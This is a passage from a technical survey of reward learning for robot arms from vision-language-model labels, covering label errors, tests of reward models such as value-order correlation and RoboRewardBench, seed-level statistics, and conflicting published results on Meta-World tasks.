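Li and colleagues then replaced the scripted oracle with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM. The tasks were CartPole, where the goal is to keep a pole upright on a cart, and Soccer, where the arm moves a ball into a goal. For comparison, they also trained policies on labels with the same share of uniform errors. Higher returns are better, so on CartPole the best results are those closest to zero:

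| Task and model | Wrong labels | Return, VLM labels | Return, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | -201 | -2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | -158 | -22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | -46 | -23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest VLM got almost half of its CartPole labels wrong, and the policy still learned the task. When the same share of errors was spread uniformly across the pairs, the policy failed completely. Li and colleagues explain that most of the VLM's mistakes were on pairs where the pole leaned at similar angles. An average error rate doesn't show which pairs were mislabeled. For example, if 90% of the pairs were too close to call and the VLM guessed on those, but it got only 8% of the other pairs wrong, the overall error rate would be 45.8%. The clear pairs would still teach the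 reward model that an upright pole is better than a falling one. Confusing two slight leans also does little harm in CartPole.

None of the models produced a policy that solved Soccer. Some of the errors were also on similar images, but others concerned the goal itself. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the VLM described it as out of view. Policies trained with uniform errors also failed, so the structure of the errors can't be the whole explanation. Soccer results from other studies conflict, which makes it harder to say how much of the failure is due to the labels.

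Li and colleagues also found that learning on CartPole was faster with labels from the 7B model than with labels from the larger models, and suggest that a weaker labeller may sometimes produce better labels for training. The evidence for this is thin. Each larger model was tested with only one seed, and final returns on CartPole improve with every increase in label accuracy.

### Asking a more reliable labeller

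If noisy labels alone can't reveal every mistake, some labels have to come from a better source. ROVED, a method by Ghosh and colleagues, therefore combines a CLIP-style labeller with a better but more expensive judge. In *Preference VLM*, which describes an earlier version called PrefVLM, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) tried RIME's filter without the judge's labels and found that it didn't help much. The reward model learned from bad labels, and the filter then used that model to decide which labels to trust, which amplified the errors. With 1,000 labels from the judge, PrefVLM matched PEBBLE trained on 2,000 such labels on five Meta-World tasks.

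ROVED starts with 250 labels from the resource-intensive judge. Every 3,000 steps, the lighter labeller compares 128 pairs of 50-step segments, and ROVED sends up to 32 doubtful pairs to the judge. The labeller also learns to predict the robot's action from two consecutive images, which helps it adapt as the policy's behaviour changes. Without this extra training, success rose at first and later fell.

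Across eight Meta-World tasks with five seeds each, ROVED matched PEBBLE with about 50% fewer expensive labels on most tasks, 67% fewer on Sweep Into and 80% fewer on the drawer task. Reusing a cheap labeller that had already adapted to a related task further reduced the number of expensive labels, in the best case from 25,000 to 2,500.

Ghosh and colleagues define the oracle as a human or a VLM, but don't specify which one they used in the main experiments. The PrefVLM paper calls the same kind of labels human feedback. The experiments needed tens of thousands of labels, so a scripted oracle seems much more likely than a person. If so, the 50 to 80% saving applies to an oracle that never makes a mistake. For AI labelling, the 50% saving in the smaller test with a real VLM is the better guide.

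The selection rule can also miss the kind of error in the four-image example. It treats a pair as doubtful only if the initial label clearly contradicts the reward model. If the reward model scores a nearly open and a fully open drawer about equally, either label has a loss of only about 0.69, so ROVED will usually trust the initial label and not send the pair to the judge.

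## Testing a reward model before a policy trains on it

A policy can train for a day on a bad reward model and learn nothing useful. Scoring a few dozen recorded attempts with the reward model beforehand takes minutes and exposes many of its faults. Some of those recordings must be failures, because a reward model can do very well on successful runs without being able to tell whether the robot completed the task, such as opening a drawer.

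### Held-out comparisons and reward curves

The first check uses labelled pairs set aside before training, so it needs no new recordings. It measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the image labelled as preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

If the VLM labelled the held-out pairs, the test measures how closely the reward model copies the VLM, including its mistakes. When 30% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model agrees with only 70% of them. Labels from a person or from the simulator's ground-truth reward are better. A person working at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors would need 10 to 17 minutes to label 200 pairs. The pairs should also come from episodes the reward model never trained on. Neighbouring frames of an episode are nearly identical, so splitting them between training and testing makes the test too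 easy.

The second check is to plot the reward along a successful run. For the drawer task, the reward should rise as the drawer opens and peak when it is fully open. In 2024, Wang and colleagues plotted the learned reward beside true progress, such as how far the drawer had moved, for successful expert runs of the drawer, Soccer and Sweep Into tasks. They rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. The reward learned from comparisons followed true progress more closely than the one learned from the VLM's raw scores, but it was noisy and had many local minima, where the reward dips and then recovers.

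Each curve is an average over three reward models from different seeds. Averaging smooths out noise, so the reward that any single policy trained on was probably noisier than the plot. The curves are also rescaled, so a reward that rises by 0.05 over the whole run can look the same as one that rises by 2.

A short dip in the learned reward does little harm if the rewards after it are higher, but a peak in the wrong place can teach the arm to stop before finishing the task. The learned reward was highest where progress was greatest on the drawer and Soccer tasks, but not on Sweep Into. Yet Sweep Into is the task where the policy trained on VLM labels beat the one trained on labels from a scripted oracle. A flawed reward curve is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that training will fail.

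### Time order and failure detection in four invented runs

The remaining checks are easiest to follow with numbers. In the four invented runs below, the arm makes the same movements each time: it reaches for the handle, closes the gripper and pulls back. In the failed run, the gripper slips off and pulls back empty. In the successful run, the drawer is a little further open in every frame. The numbers are the rewards for five frames of each run:

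| Run | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, drawer closed | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Quarter open at the end | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half open at the end | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Successful, fully open | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

**Value-order correlation** (VOC) measures whether the reward rises with time in a successful run. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, introduced it because training a policy for every task and robot is too expensive, and earlier researchers had judged a few curves by eye. They rank the frames by reward and correlate that ranking with the order in time. If no two rewards are equal, the rank correlation is

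$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of frames and $d_i$ is the difference between a frame's position in time and its position by reward. In the successful run, frames 3 and 4 are swapped, so two of the differences have size 1 and the rest are 0. The result is $1 - 12/120 = 0.90$, where 1 is perfect and -1 is fully reversed.

**Kendall's tau** measures whether the reward puts whole runs in the right order. It takes the final reward of each run and looks at every pair of runs:

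$$\tau_a = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The four runs make six pairs, of which the reward model ranks three correctly and three incorrectly. It scores the failed run above both the quarter-open and the successful runs, and the half-open run above the successful one. Tau is therefore 0, the value expected from random scores.

**The success-failure gap** is the average final reward of successful runs minus that of failed runs. Here it is $0.88 - 0.89 = -0.01$, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

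This reward model would pass a test of time order but be useless for training. The five rewards add up to 2.65 in the failed run and 2.48 in the successful one, so a policy would earn more reward by missing the handle. Held-out comparisons might not reveal the problem either. The model correctly orders nine of the ten pairs of frames within the successful run, but only half of the pairs formed from the last frames of the four runs.

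Reward models for robots are often trained on videos of successful demonstrations, with each frame labeled by the share of the video that has passed. When the task is opening a drawer, the drawer opens, the arm pulls back and time passes all at once, so a network can fit the labels by tracking any of the three. If it tracks the arm, it will also give a high reward to an arm that pulls back with nothing in its grip. Adding more successful videos to the test would not expose this error.

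VLMs can take the same shortcut without robot training. Ma and colleagues found that a VLM shown the frames in order tends to return steadily rising values for every video, regardless of quality. They therefore show it the first frame and then the rest in shuffled order, so it has to judge each frame by its content.

Real reward models can also score well on VOC and poorly on tau and the gap. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained one version of their model only to predict progress. It had a VOC of 0.93, but a tau of 0.31 and a gap of 0.08. Adding comparisons between runs, including failed ones, raised tau to 0.64 and the gap to 0.32, while VOC barely changed, at 0.94. In another of their tests, a fine-tuned general VLM had a higher VOC than their own model without fine-tuning (0.73 against 0.65) but a much lower tau (0.10 against 0.44), so someone choosing by VOC would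 have picked the model that was worse at recognising failure.

Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, found a similar reversal with newer VLMs. In their method, a VLM describes the video without being told the task, and a separate call scores the description against an explicit definition of success. On their own test set, a plain prompt had a higher VOC than their method (0.96 against 0.91) but a lower tau (about 0.44 against 0.67).

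Liang and colleagues calculate VOC with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of a rank correlation, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from papers that use ranks. For the successful run above, the Pearson correlation is 0.96, compared with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Another test checks whether the reward falls when the robot's progress is undone, for example when the drawer slides shut again. VOC on clean demonstrations doesn't test this. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) excludes failed runs and retries from VOC and tests them separately, checking whether the reward drops and rebounds around each retry. *RoboValue* (2026) compares when the reward falls most steeply with when the error began. It also uses matched runs that start with the same failure and then continue it, recover, or try to recover without success. A reward model that follows movement could easily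 give successful and unsuccessful recoveries the same score. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested follow elapsed time rather than the state of the task when the two disagree.

### Videos against instructions

A general reward model takes an instruction as well as a video, and it should give a low reward when the robot does the wrong task well. Scoring every video with every instruction tests this. In a grid of the results, the rewards should be high where video and instruction match and low everywhere else.

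Suppose the model above also receives a video of the arm pushing a ball:

| Video | "Open the drawer" | "Push the ball" |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer opening | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Ball moving | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The usual summary is the share of each column's reward that goes to the matching video, which here is $0.88/1.68 = 52\%$ for the drawer and $0.90/1.75 = 51\%$ for the ball. A model that ignored the instruction would average 50% with two tasks, or 10% with ten, so this model hardly uses the instruction.

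Memmel and colleagues showed the VLM GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it for rewards for "unfolding the shirt". It did not point out the contradiction and wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next, which would have rewarded the robot for moving.

In Wang and colleagues' method, the small network has no text input because it learns a single goal. The grid can therefore test only the VLM that supplies the labels. A user could give the VLM pairs from the drawer task along with the wrong goal and see whether its answers change.

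### RoboRewardBench

A user who wants an existing model to provide rewards can start with published tests. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, built RoboRewardBench from 2,831 recorded episodes on 14 types of robot. The model receives a task description and a video of the whole attempt, and grades the final state from 1 to 5:

- 1: no change relevant to the goal
- 2: a small but insufficient change
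- 3: good progress, with a major requirement or several requirements unmet
- 4: one minor requirement unmet
- 5: every requirement met

Most robot datasets contain few failures, so many of the failures in the benchmark are successful videos paired with a new instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the task is to clean the pot. Other failures are successful videos cut off early. The exception is a set of 1,000 episodes from RoboArena, in which robot policies attempted tasks in the real world and people scored their progress. A human annotator checked every example in the benchmark.

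The score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one. If the five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. These are seven of the 22 VLMs tested:

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
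| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 | 1.830 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained for this kind of grading, ranked first of the 22 models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which also had robot training, ranked eleventh. Four models had an overall error above 1.2.

The RoboArena column is the more useful one for anyone about to train a policy, because robots actually produced the failures in it. But it has little influence on the ranking, because the overall error is an equally weighted average over 23 groups of recordings. RoboArena counts for only 1/23 of the score, even though it supplies over a third of the episodes.

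GPT-5 mini's second place may slightly overstate its ability, since Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also used it to plan the altered instructions and to reject examples whose grades looked wrong. But it also beat the larger GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people set the original scores, so its role in preparing the examples can't easily explain its whole lead.

Accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5 had an error of 0.28 on one group of household tasks and 1.37 on a group of tabletop tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's error ranged from 0.28 to 1.79. Even RoboReward 8B's error ranged from 0.10 on simple pick-and-place to 1.39 on a two-armed robot handling a towel. A good overall score therefore does not replace grading twenty or thirty episodes from one's own robot and camera.

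General VLMs have since caught up with the specialised model. Memmel and colleagues report an overall error of 0.63 for both GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt and a very high reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra with their two-part method. The method reduced error more for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.92 to 0.70.

The mean error also hides which mistakes a model makes. An error of 0.8 could mean that it is one grade off in 80% of episodes, or that it gives a 5 to a complete failure in 20% of them and is right about the rest. The second model would be much worse to train on. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues show three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, taken from attempts by a real robot:

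| What happened | Grade given |
|---|---|
| The gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed | 5 |
| The robot pulled the drawer open | 2 |
| The robot held a toy monkey above the towel it was meant to put it on | 5 |

They then asked the model to describe each video. It named the objects correctly every time but misdescribed the event that decided the outcome. For the closed drawer, it described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling, which never happened. For the open drawer, its description stopped before the pull. For the monkey, it described the toy being lowered onto the towel. The model seems to have filled in what usually happens next in such videos, which would also explain why failed attempts that look purposeful get high grades.

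Some evidence suggests that a reward model's error on recordings predicts how well a policy will learn from it. In three simulated tasks, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained policies on rewards from several checkpoints of a reward model and from the VLM it was trained from. The correlation between the accuracy of the reward and the policy's final success rate was 0.83. Much of the variation is between poorly trained and well-trained reward models, so the correlation is weaker evidence for preferring a model with an error of 0.67 to one with an error of 0.69.

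### Rewording the instruction

A reward model should give a video the same reward whether the instruction is "pull the drawer out" or "open the drawer by pulling it", because the two mean the same thing. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 real-robot recordings and 21,673 verified paraphrases, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases change the words, some the sentence structure, and some how the instruction expresses the action and the goal.

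Rewording alone could change the predicted progress substantially, and in some cases it changed the verdict on identical behaviour from failure to success. The problem affected both proprietary and open VLMs and was worse for paraphrases further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Reward models trained on robot recordings were much more stable.

The paraphrase test checks that a reward model's output stays the same when the instruction is reworded. A model that ignored the instruction would pass perfectly, so the test needs to be run with the grid of videos and instructions, which checks that the output changes when the task does.

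Rewording the goal affects a robot's training most when it changes the order of the scores, for example by ranking a half-open drawer above a fully open one. More labels would not average this error out, because a run normally uses the same goal phrase throughout. With AI preference labels, a user can show the VLM the same 50 pairs with four or five wordings of the goal and count how many answers change. If many do, the goal probably needs a more concrete description, such as one based on the visible green line that Luu and colleagues used for their real drawer.

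### What fixed recordings leave out

All of these checks score recorded behaviour and weight each situation by how often it appears in the recordings. Training a policy changes those frequencies, because the policy repeats whatever earns the most reward.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images of failed attempts, and the reward model correctly gives 999 of them a reward of 0. It gives the remaining image, in which the gripper covers the gap above the drawer, a reward of 1. The average error is only 0.001, but a policy that learns to hold the gripper in that position collects the full reward at every step and never opens the drawer. A smaller test set would probably not contain that image.

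Flaws that a policy could exploit seem to be common in robot reward models. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, examined three leading models and found that the models systematically gave too much reward to unsafe contact, poor execution and shortcuts that only look like success. They attribute these errors to a shortage of failed and dangerous behaviour in the training data, and found that adding even a modest amount of it reduced the false positives.

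Adding episodes from a half-trained policy makes the test set more realistic, but it covers only the reward model errors that this policy has already encountered. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* lists one benchmark, CriticHack, that tests directly for exploitable errors by optimising a policy against a frozen reward model. This requires a training run, which the other checks are meant to avoid.

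## Comparing trained policies across seeds and tasks

A reward model that does well on recordings can still train a bad policy, so the deciding test is to train a policy with it and count how often that policy completes the task. The success rate also depends on the learning algorithm, the length of training, the camera view and luck. Published success rates for RL-VLM-F on the drawer task range from about 20% to 92%.

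### Changing only the reward

A fair comparison uses the same learning algorithm, number of simulator steps and query budget for every method, and changes only the source of the reward. Wang and colleagues kept all the policy's learning settings the same when they compared RL-VLM-F with other rewards from pretrained models. Luu and colleagues also used the same VLM and the same random choice of questions for the methods that learned from VLM answers. In their household tasks, where exploration is especially hard, they added three human demonstrations of each task to every method's replay buffer.

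Baselines that use the simulator's ground truth help to explain a poor result:

- A policy trained on the dense hand-written reward shows what the learner can achieve with a detailed signal. If it fails too, the fault may lie in the learner, the exploration or the number of steps.
- A policy trained on a sparse reward shows whether the learned reward adds anything to a success check.
- A scripted oracle replaces only the VLM's labels, so a gap between the two points to those labels.

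When Katkuri and colleagues tested Door Close, their oracle baseline closed the door in every test with all five seeds, while RL-VLM-F averaged a 39% success rate. The robot could learn the task in 100,000 steps, so the shortfall probably comes from the VLM's labels or from the reward model trained on them.

Luu and colleagues trained two policies to open a real drawer, using the same offline algorithm and the same 50 demonstrations. The baseline policy, trained with a sparse reward, opened the drawer 37% of the time, and the policy trained with a reward learned from VLM ratings opened it 60% of the time.

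The final test should use the ground-truth check, but papers differ in which metric they report. Zhao and colleagues report the share of subgoals completed, so a robot that always completes two of three subgoals scores 67% without ever finishing the task. Wang and colleagues report success rates for their three Meta-World tasks but total reward for the other four.

### RL-VLM-F against a scripted oracle

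In Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, RL-VLM-F fell short of the scripted oracle on only one of the seven tasks, cloth folding. On most tasks, it also ended training performing about as well as a policy trained directly on the dense reward. These results are learning curves with shaded standard errors, and with five seeds, methods whose curves ended close together could still differ moderately in either direction.

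On Sweep Into, RL-VLM-F beat the oracle, perhaps because the hand-written reward gives credit for an unnecessary grasp. Wang, Zhao and colleagues later found that PRIMT, which used a different VLM and a different labelling method, also beat its oracle on this task. Their oracle also took its labels from the benchmark's reward. This second result makes chance a less likely explanation and is consistent with a flaw in the reward.

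### Six Meta-World tasks in 2026

Wu and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F as a baseline for SPEAR, with the open model InternVL3-78B as the judge for both. They tested each policy on 50 episodes every 10,000 steps and averaged the results over the last tenth of training. The other baselines were PEBBLE with a scripted oracle, Text2Reward, in which a VLM writes the reward as a program, and VLM-RM, which scores how well an image matches the goal text. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations over five seeds:

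| Task | SPEAR | RL-VLM-F | Text2Reward | PEBBLE | VLM-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 86.4 ± 12.7 | 33.9 ± 21.4 | 34.8 ± 32.9 | 10.0 ± 11.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Drawer Close | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 98.8 ± 3.1 | 95.8 ± 4.8 | 88.1 ± 3.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Button Press (from above) | 67.0 ± 17.8 | 17.9 ± 16.6 | 53.7 ± 27.5 | 41.2 ± 7.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Soccer | 95.1 ± 3.9 | 75.4 ± 11.6 | 8.9 ± 5.4 | 91.0 ± 13.3 | 14.1 ± 22.3 |
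| Door Close | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 95.7 ± 7.6 | 99.8 ± 0.5 | 73.0 ± 11.5 | 3.7 ± 5.1 |
| Window Open | 84.9 ± 5.7 | 69.2 ± 5.3 | 87.7 ± 12.7 | 5.3 ± 4.1 | 71.6 ± 14.1 |
| Average | 88.9 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 51.4 | 14.9 |

SPEAR leads RL-VLM-F by an average of 23.8 points, calculated from the paper's table (the text gives 23.3). Drawer Open and Button Press account for 71% of that lead. The average gap on the other four tasks is about 10 points.

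RL-VLM-F and Text2Reward have almost the same average, but RL-VLM-F did far better on Soccer and Text2Reward did better on Button Press. The averages in the bottom row are therefore little help in choosing between image comparisons and a written program.

SPEAR includes its own exploration aids, so the table compares complete systems. PEBBLE, the oracle baseline, chose which pairs to label by uncertainty, while RL-VLM-F drew them at random, so PEBBLE's lower average doesn't show that VLM labels are better than correct ones. Wu and colleagues did not include a policy trained directly on the dense reward, so their results don't show whether 67% on Button Press is close to what the learner can achieve.

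### What five seeds can show

Two runs of the same method can end very differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several causes, including the network's random starting weights, random exploration and the order in which the algorithm draws stored experience. Researchers summarise this variation in two ways, and both appear after a ± sign. The standard deviation, $s$, describes how much individual runs differ. The standard error describes the uncertainty in their average:

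$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of seeds. With five seeds, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation. Wu and colleagues report standard deviations, while Katkuri and colleagues report standard errors. RL-VLM-F's drawer results of 33.9 ± 21.4 in one paper and 92 ± 4.9 in the other therefore seem to differ more in consistency than they do. As standard deviations, the two figures are 21.4 and 11.0.

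For Wu and colleagues' drawer result, the standard error is $21.4/\sqrt{5} = 9.6$. A 95% confidence interval for five runs extends 2.78 standard errors on each side, a multiplier that comes from Student's t-distribution:

$$33.9 \pm 2.78 \times 9.6 \approx 7\% \text{ to } 60\%.$$

The more familiar multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval of 15% to 53%, which is too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this multiplier applies only when the true variance is known, and five runs give a rough estimate of it at best.

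Even the wider interval assumes that results cluster around their average, and robot success rates often don't. On Door Close, the five seeds of Katkuri and colleagues' one-call version of the comparison method finished at 0%, 0%, 75%, 20% and 100%. The average is 39%, and the nearest run is 19 points away. A study that ran only three of these seeds could have reported an average anywhere from 7% to 65%. With so few runs, listing the individual results is more informative than giving an average with an error bar.

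To compare two methods, the useful quantity is the interval for their difference. On Button Press, SPEAR scored 67.0 ± 17.8 and Text2Reward 53.7 ± 27.5, a difference of 13.3 points. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{17.8^2}{5} + \frac{27.5^2}{5}} = 14.6,$$

and the 95% interval runs from 21 points in Text2Reward's favour to 48 points in SPEAR's. These runs can't tell the two methods apart, but they don't show that the methods are equally good either. If the difference and the spread stayed the same, each method would need about 25 seeds for the interval to exclude zero. On the drawer, by contrast, SPEAR's lead over RL-VLM-F is 52.5 points, with an interval of roughly 26 to 79, so five seeds are enough.

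Running many tests also makes it more likely that some will show a difference by chance. Katkuri and colleagues compared two ways of training on VLM rankings, one that fits each ranking as a whole and one that splits it into pairs. They ran nine tests across three tasks and three ranking lengths. One test gave a p-value of 0.045, under the usual threshold of 0.05. But if the two methods were equally good and the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one result below 0.05. Correcting for the nine tests raised the p-value to 0.405.

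### Best checkpoints and final checkpoints

Success rates often rise and fall during training, so the choice of checkpoint affects the result. Reporting the best checkpoint's result inflates the score even if the policy never changes. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 50% at each of ten checkpoints, and each checkpoint is tested on ten episodes. The highest measured success rate will be about 74% on average. With 50 episodes per checkpoint, it will be about 61%.

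Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found a published ranking that depended on the evaluation protocol. CURL, a method for learning to play video games, appeared to beat an older method, DER, but CURL's score came from a protocol that used maximum scores. When they tested DER with the same protocol, it scored far above CURL's published result.

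Wu and colleagues avoid this bias by averaging over the last tenth of training, which covers about 500 test episodes per seed. Katkuri and colleagues also avoid it by using the final checkpoint, but they test it on only 20 episodes. A policy with a true success rate of 80% would often score 70% or 90% on such a test. More episodes would reduce this error by measuring the same trained policy more precisely, but only extra seeds would show how other runs turn out.

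The PLARE results reported earlier, which use the best stretch of training, can't be set beside either paper's figures.

### Averaging over tasks

In Wu and colleagues' table, the overall result for RL-VLM-F is 65.1 ± 10.9. The 10.9 is the average of the six standard deviations, which is not the uncertainty of the overall average. If the runs on different tasks are independent, their random errors partly cancel, and the standard error of the average is

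$$\frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_6^2}{5}} = 2.3 \text{ points}.$$

For SPEAR it is 1.7 points. The 95% interval for SPEAR's 23.8-point lead is then about 18 to 30 points, so new seeds on these six tasks would very probably show a clear lead again.

SPEAR's performance on other tasks is much less certain. Its lead over RL-VLM-F ranges from 1 point on Drawer Close to 52 on Drawer Open. If the six tasks were a random sample of manipulation tasks, the interval for the average lead would be about 1 to 47 points. Even this interval may be too optimistic, because researchers don't choose tasks at random. Katkuri and colleagues, for example, avoided tasks whose completion causes only a small visual change.

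Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating the uncertainty of an average with a stratified bootstrap. A program draws five results with replacement from the five runs on each task, averages them over all tasks, and repeats this thousands of times. The range covering the middle 95% of these averages is the confidence interval. The method does not assume a bell-shaped distribution, but it can only resample the original runs, and they found that the interval is too narrow with three runs per task.

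"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few extreme scores than an ordinary mean, but it can hide a robot's failure on an entire task. Six tasks with five seeds per task make 30 runs, and the lowest quarter is seven or eight of them. A method could fail all five runs on one task without any of those failures counting towards its score.

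The performance profile, another of their suggestions, suits these data better because it shows the share of runs that reach each level of success. Across Katkuri and colleagues' three tasks, 13 of the 15 oracle runs reached at least 80% success, compared with 6 of the 15 RL-VLM-F runs. Five of those six were on the drawer task. The RL-VLM-F average of 53% does not show that the method worked reliably on that task and rarely on the other two.

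### Conflicting results on the drawer and Soccer

The published results for RL-VLM-F on these two tasks disagree by more than seed variation can explain:

| Study | VLM | Comparisons per run | Seeds | Drawer | Soccer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini-Pro | up to 20,000 | 5 | Matched the oracle | Matched the oracle |
| Luu and colleagues | Gemini-1.5-Pro | 10,000 | 3 | Close to the original result | Below the original result |
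| Wu and colleagues | InternVL3-78B | 4,000 | 5 | 33.9% | 75.4% |
| Katkuri and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 728 | 5 | 92% | Not tested |

Results also differ across other studies. Huang and colleagues got a success rate of about 20% on the drawer task, and Li and colleagues' policies never solved Soccer with labels from Qwen2.5-VL. In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare final images that had the robot's path drawn on them. They report success rates of around 70 to 80% on the drawer task, Soccer and Sweep Into, compared with below 50% for standard approaches.

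The two most recent drawer results have 95% intervals of about 7 to 60% and 78 to 100%, so unlucky seeds are a poor explanation for the gap. The number of questions doesn't explain it either, because the run with the fewest questions had the best result.

A better VLM could account for some of the difference, but a weak VLM alone would not explain why Wu and colleagues' version of RL-VLM-F struggled with the drawer and did well on Soccer, while Luu and colleagues' version did well with the drawer and struggled on Soccer. On Door Close, RL-VLM-F reached 95.7% in Wu and colleagues' tests and only 39% in Katkuri and colleagues', although Katkuri and colleagues had the better result on the drawer. Wu and colleagues' longer training (a million steps, compared with Katkuri and colleagues' 100,000) may explain their better result on Door Close, but it makes their worse result on the drawer harder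 to understand.

Several other differences could matter:

- **Camera and robot.** Three of the four studies hid the robot in the images, and two of those also moved the camera. Wu and colleagues do not mention doing either.
- **Starting position.** A study that kept Meta-World's normal starting position, instead of moving the gripper close to the object as Wang and colleagues did, would have a harder task under the same name.
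- **Prompt.** Katkuri and colleagues worded the goals more specifically than Wang and colleagues did. They told the VLM to prefer the image in which the drawer was visibly farther open, and for Door Close they told it to judge the angle of the door and ignore the gripper. Wu and colleagues do not specify whether their RL-VLM-F baseline used the original prompt or their revised one.
- **Learner.** All four studies used soft actor-critic, but with different settings. Katkuri and colleagues, for example, limited the size of the critic's targets and updates. Such changes can speed up or stabilise learning without improving the reward.

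Results can differ even when researchers reuse published code. Luu and colleagues ran Wang and colleagues' implementation of the CLIP baseline and got better results than the original paper had reported.

No study has changed these factors one at a time, so the cause of the conflict is unknown. A useful first experiment would run one code base on the drawer task with both InternVL3-78B and GPT-5.6 Luna, then repeat it with the arm visible and with the normal starting position. Until then, a new method's score needs to be compared with baselines run in the same set-up, because the same method could look much better or much worse than RL-VLM-F depending on which published score is used.

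## Using one reward model on tasks it has not seen

If a user has used RL-VLM-F to teach a robot arm to open a drawer and now wants the arm to push a ball into a goal, only the prompt template carries over. The VLM has to label a new set of images, and the user has to train a new reward model on those labels.

With a general reward model, the user can specify a new task by changing the instruction, without retraining the model. This saves a lot of labelling, provided the rewards are still correct for tasks that were not in the training data.

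### What can be new about a task

Papers use "unseen" for a task in which the instruction, objects, background, camera angle or type of robot differs from those in the reward model's training data. In Meta-World the arm and table stay the same, so a new task changes only the goal and perhaps the object. A laboratory that buys a new arm and sets up its own camera may change all of these at once.

A new goal can also be similar to an old one. A reward model trained on Drawer Open has already learned from many images of that drawer, and to score Drawer Close it mainly has to reverse the order of its scores.

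### Robometer's three losses

Robometer is the general reward model that Liang and colleagues built from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM. During training it receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. A learned marker follows each frame of the first video, and one more follows the second video. Small networks attached to these markers predict how far the task has progressed, whether it is complete, and which video shows the better attempt. Each frame's marker can use only that frame and earlier ones, so Robometer can score an attempt that is still under way.

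The training loss has three terms with equal weight:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{progress}} + \ell_{\text{success}} + \ell_{\text{preference}}.$$

In a successful run with $T$ frames, the target progress for frame $t$ is $t/T$. The network assigns probabilities to ten bins between 0 and 1, and a cross-entropy loss compares these probabilities with the target. The reward is the average of the bin values, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

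The success target is 0 before the task is complete and 1 afterwards. People often keep recording after they have finished, so Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each dataset and set a cut-off, usually 80 to 95% of the way through. Frames after the cut-off count as complete.

Robometer's preference loss uses $P$, the predicted probability that the first video shows the task done better. The loss is $-\ln P$ if the first video is better and $-\ln(1-P)$ if it is not. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, Robometer processes both videos together, so it can compare them directly. When Liang and colleagues used Bradley-Terry instead, Kendall's tau on recordings from new real-world scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.33.

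When a robot trains, Robometer scores one video at a time, and the reward is its progress prediction, not its preference output. Training on comparisons improves that prediction indirectly, by changing the weights that all three outputs share. The progress loss sets the zero point and the scale, which comparisons alone leave undetermined.

The reward model's scores still depend on how the instruction is worded. On a long coffee-making task, progress scores stalled or sometimes fell when the instruction was brief, but rose through the successive stages when it was detailed.

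### Where Robometer's pairs come from

Liang and colleagues assembled just over a million recordings, from 21 types of robot and from people doing household tasks. They call the collection RBM-1M. A program makes training pairs from it in three ways:

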